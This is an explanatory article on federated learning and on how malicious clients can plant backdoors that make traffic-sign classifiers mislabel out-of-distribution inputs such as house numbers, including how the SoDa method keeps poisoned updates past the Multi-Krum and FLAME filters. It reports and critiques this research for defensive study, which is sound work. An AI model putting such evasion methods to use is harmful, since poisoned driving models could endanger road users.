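# Poisoning federated learning to misbehave on out-of-distribution inputs

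## How does federated learning work, and what is an out-of-distribution input?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, such as a phone user or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A coordinating computer averages these changes into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind. What people type and photograph on their phones is well suited to training keyboards and photo apps, but it also includes passwords and private messages that should not be collected in a data centre.

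Because the coordinator never sees the participants' private data, it cannot check that data, and a dishonest participant can train on anything. That participant can teach the shared model to give a chosen wrong answer on inputs unlike its ordinary training data, while the model still does its intended task about as well as before.

### One round of training

The participants are called clients, the coordinator is the server, and the model they produce together is the global model. Training runs in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual sequence. The server picks some clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains its copy on local data, typically by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. The client then uploads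 its update, which is its new parameters minus the ones it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model and begins the next round. On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

The basic averaging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. With $\theta^{t}$ for the global parameters at the start of round $t$ and $\theta_k^{t}$ for the parameters that client $k$ reaches by local training, it reads

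$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k^{t}, \qquad \Delta_k^{t} = \theta_k^{t} - \theta^{t},$$

where $K$ clients take part, client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over those clients.

For example, a model parameter has the value 0.50, and five clients send updates to it. Four of them hold 100 examples each and upload updates of +0.04, +0.06, +0.02 and +0.08. The fifth holds 600 examples and uploads +0.10. The average weighted by number of examples is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the parameter moves to 0.58. If every client had the same weight, the average would be 0.30 / 5 = 0.06 and the new value 0.56.

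Suppose the fifth client is malicious and uploads −0.40. With equal weights, the average update is (0.20 − 0.40) / 5 = −0.04, and the parameter drops to 0.46 even though four of the five clients pushed it up. Weighting by dataset size gives 0.02 − 0.24 = −0.22, which lowers the parameter much further, to 0.28. The server also relies on the client's own report that it has 600 examples. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that much of the security literature therefore replaces $n_k/n$ with $1/K$, so that a client gains nothing by exaggerating the size of its dataset. Other papers keep the original weights, so two results "under FedAvg" may come from different rules.

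Averaging neural networks does not always produce a usable model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network. FedAvg relies on this by starting every client in a round from the same broadcast model. A malicious client also starts from that model, which probably helps its poisoned update survive the averaging.

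### What the server cannot see

The standard design deliberately gives the server no view of a client's data or training process (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*). The server receives a long list of small numbers and cannot simply look up which pictures or labels produced them.

Updates still leak some information. McMahan and colleagues point out that when a simple model works from lists of words, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but nothing about any single one. This also stops defences from inspecting individual updates to catch attackers. Studies of defences usually assume that the server can see individual updates. Dao and colleagues let the server see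 each update in full but give it no clean data of its own, arguing that holding such data would contradict the privacy premise of federated learning.

Honest clients also differ from one another, so an unusual update is weak evidence that a client is malicious. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is a separate draw from the same source. Client datasets are rarely IID, and those that differ in size, classes or style are usually called non-IID. Avent and colleagues list the ways this happens. Clients may hold different classes (kangaroos live only in Australia and in zoos), or the same class may look different from place to place, as parked cars do under snow. People write the same word with different slants. Clients may also attach different labels to the same input, and some hold far more data than others. If a fleet of cars in the mountains often photographs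 falling-rock warnings, its honest update may stand out beside those of city fleets.

Most experiments simulate only the uneven spread of classes. They commonly split an ordinary dataset among simulated clients using a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a whole into portions. Its parameter α sets how even the portions are, and at low α a client may hold little besides two or three classes. Dao and colleagues found that published attacks and defences were tested at α = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which is one reason to compare their results carefully.

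### A few institutions or millions of phones

Clients in federated learning can be organisations or individual devices. Cross-silo federated learning typically involves 2 to 100 organisations, which the server can identify and which are nearly always available. Most of them take part in every round. Cross-device federated learning may involve up to ten billion phones or other devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that 5% or more of the devices in a round drop out, and that any one device will probably take part only once in training a given model.

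The type of client affects what an attacker can do. A single compromised phone may have no effect, while a single compromised hospital could have an enormous effect and could repeat its attack in every round. The attacker share, which is the fraction of clients that are malicious, does not reflect this difference, because 10% could be two hospitals out of twenty or a hundred thousand phones out of a million.

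Federated learning is best established on phones. By 2019 Google used it for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for the recogniser behind "Hey Siri". Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning projects among institutions, and report in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* that adoption there is still limited. The interviewees cited obstacles including privacy law, the cost of agreeing on common standards, and trust between the parties. So for now, fewer large systems operate among institutions, where one dishonest member could do the most harm.

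### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning is an attack on a model during its training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model indiscriminately from poisoning that changes its behaviour on a small set of inputs. The federated-learning literature mostly calls the indiscriminate kind untargeted. It is easier to notice because routine monitoring detects the drop in accuracy.

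A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. In the classic example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a classifier of US traffic signs to read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The Post-it is the trigger, the feature that sets off the backdoor, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants.

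Their formal definition is broader than the example. Let $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ mean that input $x$ has some secret property of the attacker's choosing, and let $l(x)$ be the label that the attacker wants for it. The backdoored model $F_{\text{adv}}$ must then satisfy

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\text{adv}}) \ge a^{*} \quad\text{and}\quad F_{\text{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq F_{\text{honest}}(x) \ \text{ whenever } \mathcal{P}(x) = 1,$$

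where $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy on the user's own validation data and $a^{*}$ is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The first condition keeps the model in use and the second makes it harmful.

The trigger for a backdoor can be a property that some inputs already have, so the attacker doesn't need to add a pattern such as a sticker. For example, Avent and colleagues mention a backdoor that makes a model classify all green cars as birds. Being a house number is also such a property, and in that case the whole input is the trigger. NIST defines backdoor poisoning more narrowly, by a pattern that the attacker adds to both training samples and later test samples.

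Gu and colleagues considered a company that outsources training to an attacker, who controls the whole process. A malicious client in federated learning controls only its own contribution, which it can corrupt in two ways. In data poisoning, the client alters its local examples or their labels and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it tampers with the training procedure or the update itself. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because a client that can upload any update can upload the one that poisoned data would have produced.

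Tampering with updates may be much more effective than poisoning data. With one malicious client among many, Bhagoji and colleagues found that direct tampering worked but ordinary mislabelled data had little effect, even when the mislabelled examples were about as numerous as a client's whole local dataset. That result concerns a lone attacker, however, and Avent and colleagues observe that far more clients may be able to poison data than to tamper with updates, especially among phones. Larger numbers could make up for the weaker method.

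### From a stop sign to a house number

Suppose a car's camera feeds a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier computes a probability for each class of sign it was trained on and returns the most probable class, even when the image shows none of them.

For a classifier that identifies road signs, an ordinary stop sign is an in-distribution input, meaning the kind of input that the training and test data contain. A sticker on the sign changes the pixels but not the right answer. A stop sign of an old design, still found on a few back roads, also has a right answer, although the training data may contain only one or two like it. This is an edge-case input, from the tail of the main task's distribution. The number on a house beside the road is an out-of-distribution input, because it isn't a road sign and every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

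Everyone would call the house number out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers disagree about the two inputs in the middle, mainly because they disagree about which changes in the data should count. The changes are covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same, and semantic shift, in which the inputs belong to classes absent from the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, counts both, so it defines test data as OOD whenever their distribution differs from that of the training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats altered examples of known classes as in-distribution. The effect on the four inputs is as follows.

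| Input | Right answer available? | OOD if any change of distribution counts? | OOD if only new classes count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | Yes | No | No |
| Stop sign with a sticker | Yes | Yes, if the training data had no such stickers | No |
| Rare but genuine sign | Yes, if its class is among those the classifier knows | Yes, if such signs are commoner in use than in training | No, if its class is among those the classifier knows |
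| House number | No | Yes | Yes |

A third usage, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) discusses as failure detection, defines "out-of-distribution" by whether the model gets the input wrong. This may suit someone who wants to be warned of errors, but it is awkward for studying poisoning, because the stickered stop sign would change category when the model learned the backdoor.

The narrower reading is the most useful for backdoors because it depends on whether a right answer exists. Under this reading, an OOD input is of a kind that the main task's data do not contain, and ideally the model should make no prediction for it (*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). In *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) use roadside house numbers as an example of OOD triggers, but place edge-case inputs inside the main task's distribution. They argue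 that a model that generalises well may still classify edge-case inputs correctly, which would weaken a backdoor that depends on them.

The boundary between "rare" and "OOD" inputs is not sharp. A tram warning is a real traffic sign, but it belongs to a new class for a classifier trained in a city without trams. It is still much closer to the training data than a house number is. A house number is in turn closer than a photograph of a cat, because it shares its digits with speed-limit signs. The formal definitions compare whole distributions, so they don't determine whether a single image is OOD. Detectors compute a score for each input and label it OOD if the score falls below a threshold that someone has to choose.

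### The threat

The attacker controls a minority of the clients, either by taking over existing ones or by enrolling fake ones. Xu and colleagues assume fewer than half, because strong protection becomes infeasible beyond that point. The attacker chooses the data, labels and training procedure on those clients, as well as the updates they send to the server. The attacker also receives the global model in every round in which one of those clients takes part. The attacker does not control the server and cannot see what honest clients upload, and Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which defence the server runs. The attacker wants the global model to assign OOD inputs of a chosen kind, such as house numbers, to the target class. Main-task accuracy, the share of benign test inputs that the global model classifies correctly, has to stay the same, because engineers check a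 model's performance before release and would hold back one that had visibly got worse at reading signs.

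## What does a federated model do with unfamiliar inputs when nobody has attacked it?

Even if every client is honest, a traffic-sign classifier has to label an image of a house number as some traffic sign. The predicted sign and the classifier's confidence in it vary.

### Why there is always an answer

The last layer of a classifier computes one score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for an input $x$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

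$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

The largest $p_k$ is the classifier's confidence in its answer.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a house number a score of 4 for "speed limit", 0.5 for "stop" and 0 for "yield". The exponentials are 54.6, 1.6 and 1.0, which add up to 57.2, so the classifier returns "speed limit" with 95% confidence, compared with 3% for "stop" and 2% for "yield".

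Subtracting 10 from every score gives −6, −9.5 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels. The classifier can therefore be 95% confident in "speed limit" even when the scores for all three signs are very low. Its confidence depends only on how far the top score is above the others, and the three probabilities must add up to 100% whatever the picture shows.

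An extra output for "don't know" does not help unless training takes into account the reward for using it. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image classifiers on a task with a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the images became, because abstaining had never been the right answer for a training image. A network trained to predict the reward of each option abstained more often as the images became less familiar.

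### Overconfidence and caution

How confident should one expect a classifier to be on unfamiliar inputs? Two well-known results seem to give opposite answers.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on,

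$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ pulls away from all the others at a steady rate, so its softmax probability approaches 100%.

For example, suppose the three scores grow at rates of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and all the constants are zero. The top class's probability rises from 41% at $\alpha = 1$ to 94% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.7% at $\alpha = 20$, even though the classifier has no more information about the input.

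The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in a region. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) supports this result for simple ReLU networks by showing that their outputs become linear along any direction from the origin. The behaviour comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute scores from the distance to known examples, avoid this behaviour and give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from their training data.

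The theorem does not apply directly to real images, which cannot move infinitely far away because every pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images of random noise, multiplying them until a classifier was 99.9% confident in some class and then forcing the pixels back into the legal range. On each of four datasets, the classifier still labeled at least 98.7% of the resulting images with more than 95% confidence. Evidently, it is easy to construct a legal but meaningless image that a classifier labels with near certainty.

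Ordinary unfamiliar photographs had a milder effect. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers.

Kang and colleagues found that networks' predictions often became more cautious as inputs became less familiar. The predictions drifted towards one constant answer, close to the best guess someone could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 60% of the training signs are stop signs, 30% speed limits and 10% yield signs, the prediction drifts towards those percentages. The trend appeared across eight datasets of images and text.

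Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the later layers of a network respond strongly to a narrow set of patterns, which unfamiliar inputs match less well than training inputs do. The signal from an unfamiliar input therefore shrinks as it passes through the layers. What remains comes mostly from the biases, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, these constants produced predicted probabilities close to the class frequencies in the training data.

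The two results are largely compatible, because confidence in both depends on the size of the signal inside the network. Hein and colleagues let the input, and with it the signal, grow without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly used rotated, blurred or redrawn images, for which the signal shrinks, and their theory covers only inputs of limited size. Their exceptions also fit this account. Adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier, produced larger internal signals than the originals, and the predictions moved away from the constant.

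The two groups also judge confidence by different standards. A fall from 95% to 80% is an improvement, but 80% is still far too high when a classifier of animals and vehicles is shown a house number.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs or how far it goes, so we can't predict from their result what will happen with a particular kind of input. They also studied familiar classes in altered form, so applying their result to house numbers is an extrapolation.

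Even where the drift occurs, it doesn't make the labels varied. With class frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, a fully cautious classifier returns the most common label, "stop", for every unfamiliar input. Anyone who looks only at the labels will see the model consistently classify house numbers as stop signs.

### Biased answers from honest clients

An unattacked classifier tends to assign out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to a few classes with high confidence, a tendency researchers call OOD prediction bias. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in federated learning because it was causing defences to flag honest clients as malicious.

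Their simulation had 100 clients training a CIFAR-10 classifier, with ten participating in each round. They split the data using a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.3, which made the mix of classes differ strongly between clients. For OOD inputs, they ran handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset through the models that clients returned. They then drew a histogram of the predictions over the ten classes for each of five clients from the same round.

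An unbiased model would spread the characters evenly across the classes. But for some honest clients, a single class's share came close to or passed 95%, the threshold at which an earlier defence, BackdoorIndicator, flags a client as malicious. Li and colleagues also followed one client over many rounds and found that its model kept favouring the same class.

One client in this simulation was an attacker, so the honest clients may have started rounds from a global model that already contained traces of an attack. But the honest clients' histograms had high bars for some classes other than the attacker's target, which the backdoor does not readily explain. The histograms describe individual clients' models before averaging. If those models favour different classes, averaging them may weaken the bias in the global model.

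Li and colleagues treat the bias as inherent in neural networks and cite Hein and colleagues. The theorem about unlimited scaling only weakly supports this, since handwritten characters have ordinary pixel values. The histograms also show how often a model gave each answer, but not how confident it was. A model could label 95% of the characters "ship" while giving "ship" a probability of only 30% each time. Either overconfidence or the drift towards a constant could therefore produce such a histogram.

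Li and colleagues compared whole federations using the standard deviation of the prediction probabilities across classes. With ten classes, it is 0 when each class gets 10% and 0.3 when one class gets 100%. Clients with a higher value were falsely accused more often.

Non-IID data may contribute to the bias. If a client's photographs are mostly of ships and trucks, the drift that Kang and colleagues describe would shift its model's answers for unfamiliar inputs towards those classes. The histograms all come from one setting of α, so they cannot show whether non-IID data contributes.

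BackdoorIndicator's honest rejection rate, the share of honest updates it throws out, provides some indirect evidence because the defence judges clients by their predictions on OOD inputs. As α fell from 0.9 to 0.3, making the data less even, this rate rose from 23% to 31% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 58% to 46% on EMNIST character recognition, so uneven data can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because BackdoorIndicator trains the global model on randomly labelled OOD images, which itself increases the bias.

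### New classes and new styles

How a model should handle an unfamiliar input depends on what is unfamiliar about it. *FedSDWC* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clients that train a classifier on dogs photographed on grass and cats photographed in snow. The model should still label a dog in snow as a dog, since only the background is unfamiliar (covariate shift), but it should reject a cow, which belongs to neither class (semantic shift).

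Honest federated models make mistakes on both kinds of unfamiliar input, but each kind needs a different measurement. A picture in a new style still has a right answer, so we can check how often the model is right. In *FOOGD* (2024), Liao, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers with plain FedAvg on PACS, a collection of pictures of the same kinds of object in four styles. Each client held pictures in one style, and the test used a style that no client had. Accuracy was 97% on art paintings, 91% on photographs, 63% on cartoons and 35% on sketches.

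When an input belongs to a new class, every label the model can give it is wrong, so the system needs to recognise that it should not use the label. Most research on OOD detection concentrates on this case, as *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) notes. Researchers disagree about whether a new style also counts as OOD, so a detector that flags the dog in snow is right by the standards of some studies, such as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), and wrong by those of others.

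### Does low confidence reveal an unfamiliar input?

The simplest OOD detector takes the classifier's own confidence as the score that it compares with a threshold:

$$s(x) = \max_k\, p_k(x).$$

Two standard measures describe how well this works.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Suppose four road signs get confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and three house numbers get 0.97, 0.80 and 0.60. The sign has the higher confidence in eight of the twelve possible pairs of a sign and a house number, so the AUROC is 67%.

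FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Lower is better. In the small example, all four signs pass at a threshold of 0.70, but so do two of the three house numbers.

Liao and colleagues computed both measures for ordinary FedAvg models, with ten clients taking part in every round. The OOD inputs were scene photographs from the LSUN dataset. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. The table also includes accuracy on test images with altered brightness, a mild change of style. All values except α are percentages.

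| Main task | α (lower is less even) | Accuracy | Accuracy with altered brightness | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 68.0 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 86.6 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 47.5 | 67.2 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 58.3 | 54.6 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0 | 61.4 | 56.7 | 70.6 | 72.7 |

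When the CIFAR-10 data was split very unevenly among clients, the model's confidence was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing animals and vehicles from unrelated scenes. A threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 83% of the scenes. This may be partly because the model was a weaker classifier overall, with an accuracy of 68%. The differences between α = 0.5 and α = 5.0 were small.

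Central training does not remove the problem. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an FPR95 of 78% on house numbers, close to the FedAvg model's 80% at α = 0.1. The centrally trained classifier's AUROC was much better, at 85% against 62%. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that federated learning aggravates a weakness classifiers already have.

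The confidence score also leaves out useful information. *FOOGD* adds a second model that estimates how typical an input's internal features are of the training data. When Liao and colleagues attached this model to the unchanged FedAvg classifier at α = 0.1, AUROC on the LSUN scenes rose from 58% to 88%, and FPR95 fell from 83% to 51%. The classifier's features therefore already differed between those scenes and genuine images, although its confidence barely did. The full method, which also changes how the classifier trains, reached an AUROC of 91% and an FPR95 of 35%.

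The problem persists in newer and larger models. *FOCoOp* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a model that has already learned to match images with text from a very large collection. The clients keep CLIP fixed and train only a prompt, a short series of numbers that replaces words in the class descriptions. Confidence depends on how well the image matches the best description.

Ordinary federated prompt training was tested on CIFAR-100, with photographs of textures as OOD inputs. AUROC was between 68% and 74% and FPR95 between 77% and 85%, both when ten clients held separate classes and with Dirichlet splits. FPR95 did not steadily improve as the data became more even. It was 77% at α = 0.1, 82% at α = 0.5 and 80% at α = 5.0. The *FOCoOp* method, which adds prompts for concepts outside the main task, lowered FPR95 to 20% when each client held separate classes, but it still accepted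 about half of the textures on the Dirichlet splits.

A federated model that confidently labels most house numbers "speed limit" has a fault, but it hasn't necessarily been attacked. Honest training can produce the same pattern, and the preference for one class can last for many rounds. Evidence of poisoning has to come from comparing the model with a clean reference model trained in the same way from honest updates only, because the clean model may also label many house numbers "speed limit".

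## How do malicious clients plant a chosen answer for unfamiliar inputs?

An honestly trained traffic-sign classifier may label many house numbers "speed limit" without anyone having chosen that answer. Xu and colleagues showed that a minority of malicious clients can choose the answer a model gives for unfamiliar inputs. In their main experiment, a clean reference model assigned 6% of the unfamiliar images to the attacker's label, and the poisoned global model assigned 99%.

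### An unfamiliar input as poison and trigger

The attacker controls the data and training on fewer than half of the clients, but knows neither the honest clients' models nor the server's defence.

Suppose the attacker wants cars to read house numbers as speed-limit signs. The attacker collects photographs of house numbers and labels them all "speed limit". Each malicious client swaps some of its genuine traffic-sign images for these photographs, trains on the mixture and uploads its update as usual. Over many rounds, the global model learns to classify house numbers as "speed limit". Because the malicious clients also train on genuine signs, their updates still help the model with its main task.

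House numbers are therefore both the poison during training and the trigger afterwards. A sticker backdoor requires someone to put a sticker on a stop sign, and a road crew may remove it. House numbers and roadside trees are already there and don't look suspicious. Xu and colleagues call this an OOD backdoor attack and argue that it makes backdoors much more practical.

The harm also differs. A sticker can make a car miss a real stop sign, but a house-number backdoor makes the classifier report a sign where there is none, without affecting how it classifies real signs. The danger depends on the label and how the car responds. A false "stop" on a fast road could cause a collision, while a false speed limit might only slow the car down.

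A server that compares updates can detect the plain version of the attack, because house numbers differ so much from traffic signs that training on them changes a model in ways that honest training does not. Xu and colleagues tested the attack against two filters, using CIFAR-10 photographs as the main task and handwritten digits as the OOD inputs. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to the others, and FLAME groups updates by direction and discards the outliers. The malicious acceptance rate, the share of malicious updates that a defence lets through, was only 5.5% for Multi-Krum and 4.5% for FLAME.

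A refined version of the attack, SoDa, keeps the malicious models close to honest ones. With SoDa, the acceptance rate for malicious models rose to 60.5% under Multi-Krum and 63.3% under FLAME.

The filters also reject many honest updates, so malicious updates make up more of the average than these figures suggest. Multi-Krum accepted only 47.4% of honest updates, compared with 60.5% of malicious ones. With 4 malicious and 16 honest clients, an average round kept 0.605 × 4 = 2.4 malicious updates and 0.474 × 16 = 7.6 honest ones. The malicious clients were 20% of the federation but supplied 24% of the updates in the average, so the filter slightly helped them. With FLAME they supplied 21%, about what random selection would give. In response, Xu and colleagues designed BNGuard, a defence that examines statistics a network stores about its inputs.

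### The main experiment

Xu and colleagues simulated 20 clients that jointly trained an image classifier on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The OOD inputs came from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Either four (20%) or nine (45%) of the clients were malicious. The malicious clients always used SoDa, even when the server had no filter to evade.

The attack success rate is the percentage of inputs of the attacker's chosen kind, here digits, that the global model assigns to the target class. With plain averaging and a 20% attacker share on CIFAR-10, the rate reached 99.03%. Main-task accuracy was 91.80%, compared with 91.93% without an attack.

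For a baseline, Xu and colleagues averaged only the honest updates, as if a perfect filter had removed the rest. This clean model assigned 5.86% of the digits to the target class on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100, whereas an even spread over the classes would have given 10% and 1%. The clean model evidently had no bias toward the target class for digits, so the attack created one rather than strengthening an existing one.

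The study also covered eight published defences. Five are filters, which try to discard malicious updates, and three try to reduce their influence on the result. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for plain averaging, the clean reference model and four of the defences.

| What the server does | CIFAR-10, 20% malicious | CIFAR-10, 45% malicious | CIFAR-100, 20% malicious | CIFAR-100, 45% malicious |
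|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages honest updates only (clean reference) | 5.9 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Averages all updates | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| Multi-Krum (filter) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| FLAME (filter) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| DeepSight (filter) | 99.9 | 83.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| RFA (reduces influence) | 66.9 | 100.0 | 78.1 | 71.6 |

At a 20% share, only RFA, which replaces the average with a kind of median, reduced attack success much, and on CIFAR-10 the model still assigned two thirds of the digits to the target class. Under the other four defences, attack success was above 99% in every column. RFA also lowered accuracy during the attack, to 85.6% on CIFAR-10 and 54.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.8% and 71.1% under plain averaging.

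### Where the attack did worse

SoDa failed against Multi-Krum and FLAME when there were many clients with similar data. CIFAR-10 was split evenly among 100 clients, and the server picked 20 of them at random in each round. Attack success was 8.3% under Multi-Krum and 10.3% under FLAME, compared with 10.2% for the clean reference model. The filters let through fewer than 2% of the malicious updates. Without a filter, the attack still succeeded on 99.9% of the digits.

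Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the small size of the clients' datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each client gets 500 when there are 100 clients, compared with 2,500 when there are 20. A model trained on so few images fits them very closely. If some of them are digits, the model is visibly different from one trained only on animals and vehicles.

But when the same 100 clients held non-IID data, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time under both filters, because the honest models differed so much from one another that the malicious ones no longer stood out. Real phones and cars have uneven data, so this result probably applies to them better than the first.

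Uneven data did not always help the attacker, though. RLR, a defence that reverses the change to parameters on which the clients disagree, cut attack success to 0.03% on CIFAR-10 at a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.7. But success was 99.7% at α = 0.3, where the data are less even, and 99.6% in the main experiment, where they are more even, so RLR is hard to rely on. Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so the low value may be partly due to chance. FoolsGold, which weights clients by how similar their past updates are, held success to 40% at α = 0.7, but main-task accuracy was only 43%.

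The traffic-sign experiment is closest to the scenario that motivates the attack. The main task was to classify photographs of German road signs. For OOD inputs, Xu and colleagues tried small grey pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset and photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

| OOD inputs | Defence | Malicious acceptance rate (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Main-task accuracy (%) |
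|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Multi-Krum | 20.5 | 12.4 | 96.1 |
| Clothing | FLAME | 34.8 | 24.5 | 95.9 |
| House numbers | Multi-Krum | 89.5 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| House numbers | FLAME | 94.5 | 96.5 | 97.1 |

Clothing pictures were a poor trigger for the traffic-sign classifier, but when the main task was CIFAR-10, the same pictures had a success rate of about 99% under both filters. The outcome must therefore depend on how the OOD inputs relate to the main task. One plausible explanation is that house numbers, which are colour photographs of characters on outdoor surfaces, look more like road signs than grey pictures of shirts do. Training on them may therefore change a traffic-sign model less, leaving the filters less to detect.

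If that is right, it is bad news for defenders, because the objects a car passes are more likely to resemble signs than shirts are. But two kinds of OOD input are too few to establish the pattern. The traffic-sign results also lack both a run with plain averaging and a clean reference model. The nearest substitute for a clean model is the run with BNGuard, which let through only 1.5% of the malicious updates. In that run, the model assigned 5% of the house numbers to the target class.

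### Control over one kind of unfamiliar input

The attacker can apparently choose among several kinds of unfamiliar input before training, but Xu and colleagues do not show that poisoning with one kind gives control over the others. In each run, the attacker poisoned the model with one dataset of OOD images, and the researchers measured attack success on test images from the same dataset. For example, they tested a model poisoned with MNIST digits on other MNIST digits. The results support a narrower claim than the paper's statement that any OOD object can serve as a trigger.

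If a classifier is poisoned with house numbers, the backdoor may be narrow, and the model may treat a tree or a shop window as a clean model would. The attacker would then need samples of each kind of object intended as a trigger. Or the model may have learned a broader rule, such as "anything that isn't a road sign is a speed limit". That would give the attacker far more triggers, but the car would detect speed limits everywhere and somebody would soon notice. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by poisoning with one dataset and testing on several others, with a clean reference model for comparison.

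It is also unclear which feature triggers the backdoor. MNIST digits are pale strokes centred on a black background, and none of the CIFAR-10 classes looks like that. A model could reach 99% attack success by responding to the black background without learning anything about digits. The house-number results make this less of a concern, since those photographs vary in colour, lighting and background. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was still 98% under Multi-Krum and 93% under FLAME. But the house numbers used for poisoning and testing came from one collection, with the same resolution and cropping style.

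All the experiments were simulations on stored images. A real driving system would usually search the camera image for sign-like objects first and pass only those to the classifier. A house number would have to be picked out in that search and then keep triggering the backdoor as the distance and angle changed. The study shows that malicious clients can plant such a response in a classifier, but not whether a number on a real house would trigger it.

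### Could an attacker control a fifth of the clients?

The lowest attacker share that Xu and colleagues tested was 20%, which is an enormous number of devices for a large phone application. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) made this objection to the poisoning literature as a whole, where shares of 20% to 50% were normal. Some of the group worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations. A fifth of those would be 200 million phones, which would cost $5 billion at the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap device.

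An attacker could take over other people's phones instead, but would have to keep the malware hidden and update it whenever the application changes. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the company that makes the application could plausibly control a double-digit share of the clients, but would probably control the server too and not need malicious clients.

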